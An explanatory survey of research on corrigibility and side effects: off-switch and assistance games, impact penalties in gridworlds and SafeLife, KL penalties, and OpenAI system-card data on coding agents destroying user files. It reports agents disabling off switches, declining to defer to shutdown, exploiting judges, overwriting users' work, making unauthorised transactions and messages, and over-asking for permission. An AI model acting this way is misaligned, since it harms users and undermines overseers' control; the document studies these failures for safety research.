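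Freedman and Gleave found that a machine can fail to defer even when its beliefs are correct. If the game lasts 100 rounds and the human rejects the first proposal by ordering a shutdown, the machine does better to stay on and propose something else. Giving her a third answer, "wait", fixes this, because she can then reject a proposal without ending the game. Asking also takes up her time. In the off-switch example, if each question loses her 1 point, a machine that is 60% sure still asks, but one that is 95% sure acts without asking. Freedman and Gleave point out that a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be practically useless.

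Another assumption is that the human knows everything the machine does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped it, and illustrated the result with an assistant that has code for deleting some files. The user knows whether her operating system is old or new, and the assistant knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

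| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by saying yes only when her system is new, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The two do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So an assistant that shares her goals and makes no mistakes will sometimes act without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the human more information made the assistant defer less.

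In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi responds to such results by making deference a separate goal instead of relying on uncertainty to produce it. His agent weights this goal and four others, including truthfulness and a limit on its side effects, so that deference always outweighs the reward for its task. He proves that this agent defers in a single round of Garber and colleagues' version of the game.

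These objections limit what the off-switch result guarantees, but they probably don't explain why developers passed over assistance games, because developers adopted RLHF without any proof of deference.

### Planning under uncertainty and predicting people

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives two practical reasons why researchers had tried assistance games only on very small problems. The machine has to plan while unsure of the goal, and it needs a model of how a human will respond to its actions.

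Planning is hard because each of the machine's actions can affect both the world and what it will learn next. Such a task is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state, here θ, stays hidden. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any assistance game can be turned into a POMDP with a single decision-maker, who chooses the machine's action and a rule that assigns the human an action for each possible goal. This is much easier than the general problem of two players with private information, but even with 5 human actions and 20 possible goals, there are 5²⁰ possible rules, about 95 trillion.

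*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* removes this combinatorial explosion. The human knows the goal, so the algorithm can find her best action for each goal separately, which in the example means checking 100 combinations. The algorithm also allows for humans who are not perfectly rational. But the machine still has to plan over all the beliefs it might hold, and Lazarski and Fisac still considered the general problem intractable in 2026. They could exactly solve one class of games, in which a single well-chosen human action identifies the goal.

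IRL also depends on assumptions about how people choose, but an assistance game needs a fuller model of the human. To train an assistant by trial and error, researchers need a simulated human that can react to anything the assistant does, over many thousands of games. RLHF doesn't need a simulated human, because its labellers judge finished answers and nobody has to predict what a user would do next.

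### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues tackled both difficulties in a version of the video game Minecraft. A human has a plan for a house, and an AI assistant that can't see the plan helps her build it in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. They share a score, which rises by 1 point for each correct change to a block and falls by 1 point for each wrong one. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

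The researchers first tried PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, but the resulting assistants built only between 0% and 7% of the house. PPO could easily build a house when it knew the plan, but an assistant that has to guess the plan places many wrong blocks at first, and its reward also depends on what the human does. The clearest pattern in these noisy rewards was that placing blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks improved the results a little, but the researchers warn that this could teach it to stop the human from building so that it can do the work itself.

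The AssistanceZero algorithm separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next, and the search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's action. After training, the network performs just as well without the search.

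To simulate the human, they recorded five people playing 18 games and compared eight models. Models trained only to earn points built much too fast, finishing almost the whole house in ten minutes, whereas real players finished 80%. Models trained only to imitate the recordings finished at most about 40%. The best models combined imitation with planning and finished up to 75%.

They then compared the assistant with one trained first to predict what the human would do and then to imitate an expert helper, which is roughly how developers train language models before RLHF.

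| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks the simulated human had to place or break | Helpfulness rating from real players, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Trained by imitation | 3% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

Players were particularly impressed that the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

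This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a very large number of goals, but weaker evidence that they are better than current practice. The imitation-trained assistant learned from only nine recorded games of expert help. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test RLHF, because it is hard to compare single actions, such as a step to the left and a step up. The goal was also easy to describe. The assistant didn't know which house the player wanted, but it knew that she wanted a house and exactly how each block would count towards it. The experiment therefore didn't test the kind of uncertainty faced by a robot that has never encountered the idea of a valuable vase.

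Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers might train a language model in the same way, but haven't tested the idea. The players' messages would be their actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user, so that the assistant would benefit from finding bugs the user had missed. The researchers expect this training to encourage clarifying questions and to reduce the reward for only appearing to succeed. The second benefit depends on the judge, because the assistant could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as it can with a reward model.

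### Language models as simulated users

Language models have made it much easier to simulate a human, because they have already learned from a vast amount of human writing. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, used this to apply an assistance game without any training. In their method, called REVOIR, a language model responds to an ambiguous request in four steps:

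1. It lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight.
2. It estimates how well its best immediate action would serve the user, averaged over those meanings.
3. It imagines asking a question, simulates the user's answer under each meaning, and estimates how well it could act afterwards.
4. It asks the question only if the expected improvement is worth more than the user's time.

Suppose someone asks for an omelette, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that she wants ordinary milk in it and a 30% chance that she wants non-dairy milk. If the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, acting now is worth 0.7 on average, and asking first is worth 1 minus the inconvenience of the question. The assistant should therefore ask if the inconvenience is below 0.3. If the kitchen has only one kind of milk, it should not ask, however unsure it is, because the answer couldn't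 change what it does.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences of this kind. It satisfied 56% of preferences for new users and 59% for users whose preferences had served as examples in its prompt. A model fine-tuned to ask useful questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. Without examples in the prompt, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%.

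In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, users could correct a wrong answer. REVOIR then asked fewer questions, since correcting a mistake was often as easy for the user as answering a question. Ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions when set to reason at length. They seem to have used the extra reasoning to improve the answer rather than to consider what the user meant.

The users in these experiments were language models, so the results don't show how well REVOIR predicts real people. It also looks only one question ahead, and in the cooking tasks it had to ask all its questions before starting work. But it largely avoids the two difficulties that Laidlaw and colleagues described, because it uses an existing model of the human and keeps its planning very short.

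*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant without trying to infer the user's goal. The assistant learns to write only text that another language model can easily predict, and to stop where the user has a real choice to make. The user saves time on routine code and still makes the decisions.

### Training on the game and training to ask

No frontier laboratory is known to train its released models on an assistance game. The closest known work is a research project at Google. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, in conversations with a simulated user. The user has a question with several possible meanings, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. Only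 the user knows which meaning is intended. The assistant can guess, answer for several meanings, or ask, and its reward is

accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the prompt tells the assistant the values of α and β. If two meanings are equally likely and the assistant knows both answers, then before the length penalty, guessing scores 50 on average and asking scores 100 − α, so it should ask when α is below 50. In any one conversation, a lucky guess can still score higher than a sensible question, so Berant and colleagues found the sequence of actions with the highest average score across all the meanings and fine-tuned the assistant on the best conversations that followed it. The trained model adjusted its behaviour to the stated penalties, including values it hadn't seen in training, which models given only instructions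 failed to do.

This has the essential parts of an assistance game: a goal that only the user knows, a reward that depends on it, and an assistant that can learn more before acting. But it covers one narrow kind of uncertainty in short conversations, and Berant and colleagues don't report using it in a Google product. On the evidence available, assistance games are dormant in frontier training, though researchers still work on them and have run at least one small trial inside a large laboratory.

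Teaching a model to ask questions is a much weaker form of adoption. Developers can do it with demonstrations of good questions, human comparisons that favour them, or a rule that an agent must ask for confirmation before certain risky steps. Each method counts as rebuilding because it pursues part of the aim of assistance games by other means. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, standard RLHF may even discourage questions, because labellers rate single responses and a question doesn't yet give the user what she wanted. A model can also learn to ask without weighing what the user might want. For example, a coding agent whose only rule is to confirm deletions will ask before deleting a temporary file that nobody needs, but will overwrite an important file without asking.

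## Penalties for side effects

Under an impact measure, a robot loses reward for changing its surroundings, whatever they contain, so the designer doesn't have to list everything the robot might break. This protects a vase without any information about the robot's owner, whereas an assistance game protects it by making the robot unsure whether its owner wants the vase whole.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divided such a penalty into two choices. The baseline is a state of the world to compare with the current one, and the deviation measure is a number for how much the two differ. At each step the agent receives

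task reward − β × deviation(current state, baseline state)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. This is more flexible than a ban. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a rule against irreversible actions would stop it however much its user wanted the omelette. With a penalty, the large reward for the omelette can outweigh the cost of the eggs, while the small gain from a shortcut doesn't outweigh the cost of a vase.

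### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This works if only the agent changes the world. Otherwise the agent is also penalized for changes that people make, so it has a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. With relative reachability as the deviation measure, the agent took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone.

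The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. In one gridworld, a customer would eat the sushi whether or not the agent acted, so an agent penalized for deviating from this baseline has no reason to interfere. But the baseline can also lead the agent to undo its own work, which researchers call offsetting. In another gridworld, the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it fell. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline for the rest of the episode. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

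*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for an effect once, when it causes the effect, and gains nothing by reversing it later. A simple version of this baseline fails to penalize delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent is never penalized. The methods in both papers therefore compare two simulated futures, one after the action and one after inaction, with the agent doing nothing further in either. The vase breaks in only one of these futures, so the agent is penalized as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

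### Relative reachability and attainable utility

An obvious way to measure deviation is by whether the agent could still return to the baseline. But breaking one vase makes that impossible and raises the penalty to its maximum, so breaking another 99 adds nothing to the penalty.

Relative reachability counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

deviation = average over all states s of max( reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the current state, 0 )

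In the simplest version, reachability is 1 if the agent can get to a state and 0 if it can't. The six-square room with the vase has 11 states. The vase is whole in five of them, because the robot can't be on the vase's square without breaking it, and broken in the other six. At first the robot can reach all 11. After it drives over the vase it can reach only six, so the deviation is 5/11, or about 0.45. If it goes round the vase instead, the deviation is 0.

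Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues proposed, measures the agent's ability to achieve goals instead of its ability to reach states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and the agent learns a Q-value for each. The penalty is the total change in these Q-values compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

PENALTY(s, a) = sum over i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

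SCALE(s) = sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Here R is the task reward and λ is the weight. Dividing by SCALE makes the penalty a proportion, so the size of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter. Turner and colleagues reasoned that breaking things interferes with many goals at once, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers should have given it.

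AUP penalizes increases in ability as well as decreases, because a penalty on decreases alone would not deter an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve nothing afterwards, so disabling the switch raises its Q-value for almost every goal.

### Why the weight matters

Suppose the robot earns 3 for driving over the vase and 2 for taking the detour, and one of its two auxiliary goals requires an intact vase. The attainable values of these goals are 5 and 4 if the robot does nothing, and 5 and 0 if it breaks the vase. The penalty for breaking the vase is |5 − 5| + |0 − 4| = 4, and the scale is 5 + 4 = 9, so the scaled penalty is 4λ/9, where λ is the penalty's weight. Driving over the vase is then worth 3 − 4λ/9, while the detour is still worth 2 if it changes neither attainable value. In that case, the detour is worth more only if λ is above 2.25.

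A real detour would have some effect too. If it drains the battery and lowers the first value from 5 to 4, it costs 1/9 of the weight, and the weight can then be too high as well as too low:

| Weight λ | Driving over the vase | Detour | Doing nothing | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.56 | 1.89 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 6 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0 | Takes the detour |
| 20 | −5.89 | −0.22 | 0 | Stays where it is |

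The robot takes the detour for any weight between 3 and 18. If the designer doubled the task rewards, these limits would double too, and a weight of 4 would no longer protect the vase. A designer who hasn't thought of the vase can't calculate these limits in advance.

Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. That works here, because the robot starts to move when the weight falls below 18 and doesn't break the vase until the weight falls below 3. But if the detour earned only 0.6, the robot would break the vase at any weight below 6.75 and stay put at any weight above that, so no weight would make it take the detour.

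### Tests in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tried every combination of three baselines and three deviation measures in their gridworlds. In the one where a box blocks the way to the goal, relative reachability and attainable utility kept the box out of the corner with every baseline. Simple unreachability failed with every baseline because moving the box in any direction already incurred the maximum penalty. Across the sushi, vase and box worlds, the stepwise inaction baseline worked best with either of the two successful measures. Relative reachability without discounting also passed with the ordinary inaction baseline.

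The researchers set the weight by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty in each world and keeping the one that did best on the hidden score, which includes safety. Someone deploying a robot in an unfamiliar house has no such score, so these results show what the penalties can do with a well-chosen weight.

Turner and colleagues used the same AUP weight, 0.67, in five gridworlds, which was easier because the task reward was always 1. They randomly generated 30 auxiliary reward functions for each trial. The table shows which agents avoided each side effect while doing as well as possible on the task.

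| Agent | Pushing a crate into a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off switch | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
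| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, decreases only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without a model of the world | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The failures mostly follow from the choice of baseline and deviation measure. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests as well if it used their baseline and penalized increases in reachability. In the crate world, five random auxiliary rewards were enough. The fully successful agent had a perfect model of its world and could simulate nine steps ahead. Without a model, the agent couldn't compare futures, and it disabled the off switch. A penalty weight above 1 kept it from reaching the goal, because reaching the goal ended the episode and any chance of achieving the auxiliary goals.

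### SafeLife

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that the exact version of relative reachability is not practical beyond gridworlds, because it compares all pairs of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) offered a harder test, with billions of states rather than the dozens in the gridworlds. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid and earns reward for creating or removing certain patterns. Fragile green patterns in its way can fall apart if it comes close.

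Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, adapted AUP to SafeLife in three stages:

1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the game screen into a single number. This number became the only auxiliary reward.
2. Over the next million steps, a second network learned the Q-values for this reward.
3. The agent then trained on the AUP reward for 3.9 million steps, while the weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. A high weight at the start would have taught it to do nothing.

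The researchers compared an agent trained with a side-effect penalty to one trained by the same algorithm, PPO, without the penalty. They measured side effects by how much the final positions of the green cells differed from where the cells would have been without the agent.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward compared with the unpenalised agent |
|---|---|---|
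| Create patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" (2020) provides the best evidence that an impact measure can work outside toy problems. It tested agents in SafeLife, a set of grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, and penalized them for changing their ability to achieve a randomly generated goal. The penalty helped the agent avoid disturbing green cells, even though nobody had told it that they mattered. In two of the four tasks, the agent also earned more reward than it did without the penalty. The paper suggests that the penalty may have happened to guide learning in a helpful direction. Training took eight hours of GPU time per run instead of six.

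The results depended a good deal on the levels, however. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP cut side effects by only a little less than half. The agents were also tested on the same levels they had trained on. Agents trained with a cruder penalty, for any cell that differed from its starting state, did less damage than AUP agents in two of the tasks but earned less reward. In the task with random new cells, they usually wandered without earning any reward. Raising AUP's final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, which surprised the researchers because the opposite had been true in the gridworlds.

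### Objections and replies

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, objected that doing nothing is not always a safe baseline, since a car on a motorway would crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed that if the car would crash without the agent, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee on the seats. Following the road would be a better baseline, but then somebody has to work out a safe default for each kind of task, which is the kind of work the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

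The stepwise baseline also removes good reasons for undoing things. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not cancel the penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) proposed returning to the ordinary inaction baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door, and rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done, so that it has no reason to undo the task itself. Lindner and colleagues replied that many tasks have no finished state, that a large reward for finishing could outweigh any harm involved, and that an agent that keeps earning reward has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggested using a causal model to separate the consequences of the task from other effects,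 but had no solution for tasks without a clear end.

With the stepwise baseline, agents are less prone to prevent other people from changing things, at least in gridworlds. But the baseline is hard to use where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. A robot that crosses a street may alter next month's weather, and the better it can predict such effects, the larger its penalty for moving at all. Lindner and colleagues favoured Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestion to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent instead of comparing two exact futures. Most of the difference in the weather would then disappear, because other disturbances would have changed the weather anyway. As far as Lindner and colleagues knew, nobody had yet built a penalty this way.

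Describing the world in less detail helps for the same reason, but the size of the penalty then depends on the description. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant that is penalized for each kilogram of waste it releases. It would choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Relative reachability has a similar weakness because it weights every state equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning the weights from human feedback, and Turner and colleagues suggested auxiliary goals taken from related tasks, such as handling vases. Either would help, but would sacrifice the method's main attraction, that it needed no information about what people value.

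A commenter in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a 2019 LessWrong discussion, made this point more generally. Splitting a problem in two helps only if the parts can be solved separately, and the commenter doubted that one could define harmful impact without solving the rest of alignment. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, replies that critics often fault impact measures for not being a complete solution, which nobody intended them to be. This reply seems fair if the aim is only to prevent the worst irreversible damage, but it is less convincing for an everyday assistant, which has to change many things and leave others alone.

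Turner had doubts even when the results were good. In his online post about the SafeLife experiments, also called *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, he wrote that scaling up had taken less engineering than he expected, but that he remained "somewhat pessimistic" about using impact measures directly on artificial general intelligence. He later added a note calling it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, as the original post had done. A reviewer of *Towards a new impact measure*, the forum post that introduced AUP, thought Turner had taken the approach much further than seemed possible, but reviewed the post negatively on balance and read Turner's own review of it as negative too. Turner's later work, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the SafeLife experiments in a broader study of why agents seek power.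 Krakovna was still discussing the open problems of side effects in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

Academic work on impact measures has continued. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline for reinforcement learning agents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous* (2025) argues that existing measures are limited to simple environments such as gridworlds, because they require the state of the world to be observable, and advanced agents work in environments that nobody can fully observe.

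For language models, researchers have mostly measured side effects without penalising them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 frontier models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and checked for unauthorised actions such as writing to the wrong recipient. These occurred in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs where the agent achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, at 38.8%. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) measures how much control an agent has over its future, a quantity related to reachability, but uses it to evaluate agents rather than restrain them.

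Two studies from 2026 did add a penalty for side effects. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could do favours for one team that might harm an absent team. Citing earlier work on side effects, the researchers penalised harmful favours. Among favours designed as traps, the share that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of all favours that the agents did also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. This is a milder version of the problem in SafeLife, where a heavy penalty stopped the agent from moving.

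*RLVP* (2026) rewards an agent for completing its task and penalises it for breaking rules as it works, such as changing something without reading it first. In simulated system administration and customer service, agents trained this way broke almost no rules and still completed most of their tasks. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth, though the small model tested rarely completed the task with or without the penalty.

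Both studies have the same aim as an impact measure, but neither uses one. They penalise harms that somebody has specified and don't compare the state of the world with a baseline, so the agent would receive no penalty for a side effect that the researchers hadn't thought of.

Other work handles irreversible actions by means other than the reward. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites work by Krakovna and colleagues as the reinforcement learning version of its problem, and describes software guards that block tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those that change nothing, those it can undo exactly, those it can only compensate for, and those it can neither undo nor compensate for. It argues that a better model cannot reduce the losses from the last two kinds and that only better tools can, for example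 by making actions reversible by default. No frontier developer is known to train its models with relative reachability, AUP or any other penalty for general change to the world.

### Is the KL penalty an impact measure?

One might object that nearly every developer already uses an impact measure, since the KL penalty in RLHF has a baseline (the reference model), a measure of deviation (the KL divergence), and a weight. Lambert describes the penalty as the most popular way to control RLHF training as of 2026, though in *Lecture 10* he notes that training on automatic checks follows different practices.

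The KL penalty measures change in the policy, while an impact measure tracks change in the world. Suppose training changes how often a model opens its replies with "Certainly" from 1% to 99%. The divergence is 4.5, although the change is harmless. If training raises the chance that the model deletes a user's files from 1% to 5%, the divergence is only 0.04. If the reference model was just as likely to delete the files, the deletion adds no KL penalty. An impact measure would penalize the deletion in every case and the greeting hardly at all. The success of the KL penalty therefore doesn't count as adoption of impact measures.

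For a chatbot that gives one answer, penalising changes in a policy's actions is equivalent to penalising changes in the states it reaches, as Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) showed in *Correlated Proxies*. In longer tasks the two can differ greatly. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the original policy's actions, but the patients' blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range.

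Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on a reward that overweighted the cost of insulin, then scored them on the patients' health. Without a penalty, the score was −599, compared with −73 for the original policy. A KL penalty on actions raised the score only to −73, while a KL penalty on the states and actions the policy reached raised it to −49, close to the −43 of a policy trained on the correct reward. They expected the same gap between the two penalties to appear in language models as developers trained them over long conversations and with tools.

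A penalty on states reached is closer to an impact measure, but it still uses a trusted policy as its baseline, so it does not penalize any damage that policy normally does. Its weight is also hard to set, as with earlier penalties. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for a weight that would rank the best policy above both an overcautious one and one that exploited the reward. In the world with the box, such a weight existed in either none or four of ten training runs, depending on how the agent chose its actions. In two other gridworlds, no such weight existed in any run.

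*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem with using a language model as the baseline. A model trained to predict people can't be certain what they would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it has to give some probability to things they would never do. If it gives one of these a probability of 1%, the penalty for an agent that is certain to do it is only ln(1/0.01), or 4.6, about the same as for the change of greeting. The divergence from the people themselves would be infinite. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with a KL penalty and found that it exploited this uncertainty, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. In theory, a baseline that asks for help when it is unsure would avoid the problem, but they had no practical way to build one.

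## Destructive actions by coding agents since 2025

Coding agents that run commands on real computers can do more harm than agents in a gridworld, which can break only simulated vases. Since 2025, users have reported several coding agents that erased years of somebody's work. OpenAI has described its attempts to prevent such damage in a series of system cards.

### From sealed containers to people's own computers

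According to OpenAI's *Codex system card* (2025), each coding agent in the first version of Codex worked in its own cloud container, a separate virtual computer loaded with the user's code and cut off from the internet. A bad command could therefore ruin only what was in the container.

Codex can now also run on the user's own machine. By default, a sandbox blocks network access and stops the agent from editing files outside the current project, but users can lift these limits. The sandbox does not protect files inside the project, where both the agent and the user work. OpenAI warns that simple requests such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead an agent to run commands that destroy data.

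OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, a review of user complaints, describes an early problem in which the model sometimes deleted a file and recreated it when it couldn't apply an edit. This works if the agent finishes, but an interruption between the two steps leaves the file deleted. The Codex team planned to train later models not to do this and to limit risky sequences of edits in the meantime.

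### Training with a simulated user

OpenAI also noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt something destructive when they came across edits that the user had made while they were working. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), from November of that year, describes a remedy, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same one in February:

1. The agent works on a coding task during reinforcement learning.
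2. A simulated user makes edits that conflict with the agent's work.
3. The agent receives a reward if it has not reverted those edits.

Suppose the agent is renaming a function throughout a project. Meanwhile, the simulated user changes a time limit in one of the same files from 30 seconds to 60, and a test fails. The agent could run a command that restores every file to its last saved version, but this would also erase the user's change. To earn the reward, it has to keep the 60-second limit and find another way to pass the test.

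For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also added instructions to the command-line version of Codex for the model to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

Leaving everything alone is not always right, because users also ask agents to undo things. For its next round of training, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI taught agents to revert their own changes after a long session while protecting the simulated user's work. This is harder, since the agent has to keep track of who changed what. OpenAI tested four models on avoiding destructive actions in general and on difficult clean-up tasks of this kind:

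| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Clean-up: reverted perfectly | Clean-up: preserved the user's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did well on the general test but almost always failed at cleanup, which required removing other changes while leaving the user's edits in place. Whatever it had learned about preserving a user's edits did not carry over to this task. GPT-5.5 did much better after OpenAI trained for cleanup specifically, but still failed to preserve the user's work in a large share of the tests.

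### Avoiding damage and finishing the job

An agent that does nothing never overwrites a file, so it can score well on a test that only measures whether agents avoid destructive actions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) therefore gives a second score, which counts only the cases where the agent also did the task correctly. The test environment contained user changes and data that OpenAI had put there to get in the agent's way.

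| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If these scores are shares of test runs, both models succeeded in 44 out of 100 runs, but more of the newer model's failures did damage. GPT-5.5 overwrote something in 12 runs and failed harmlessly in 44, while Sol, the newer model, overwrote something in 17 and failed harmlessly in 39. The tests are deliberately hard, so these failures should be much less common in ordinary use.

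The comparison may be slightly unfair to Sol, because OpenAI had tested and deployed its earlier models with extra prompts urging caution. It trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them, partly so that the model could act more independently. Removing the prompts could account for some of the drop from 0.88 to 0.83.

### Asking before acting

OpenAI's other main safeguard is a confirmation policy, a text included in the instructions that the model receives before the user's request. It lists the situations where the model must stop and get the user's approval, such as making a purchase or sending certain messages. OpenAI trains its models to follow the policy they are given, so it can change the rules without retraining, and developers who build on the model can write their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 on asking about financial transactions, 0.99 on high-stakes messages and 0.93 on other confirmations.

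OpenAI measured the policy's effect for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It gave the models office tasks in email, web browsing, project management and similar applications, with vague instructions and easily confused files or accounts. Every task could be completed safely. The table shows how often the models caused each kind of harm.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
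|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Without the policy, the rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% for Sol to 0.0% for Astra. With the policy, which users get by default, Sol had already reached 0.0%. The policy made a large difference to Sol but a small one to Astra, which OpenAI had trained to be careful with consequential actions and, more broadly, to apply the principles in its Model Spec. The policy didn't reduce Astra's disclosures of private data, which occurred in 4.5% of cases with it and 4.3% without, though a gap that small may be chance.

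A score of zero also doesn't rule out rare failures. After 300 runs without a failure, for instance, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. And these were office tasks, so the results show little about an agent that runs deletion commands in a terminal.

Asking for confirmation also has drawbacks, as it does in assistance games. OpenAI treats it as a fault when a model asks for permission even though the task is clear and no rule requires it. A confirmation policy also works only if the model recognises that an action is risky before taking it.

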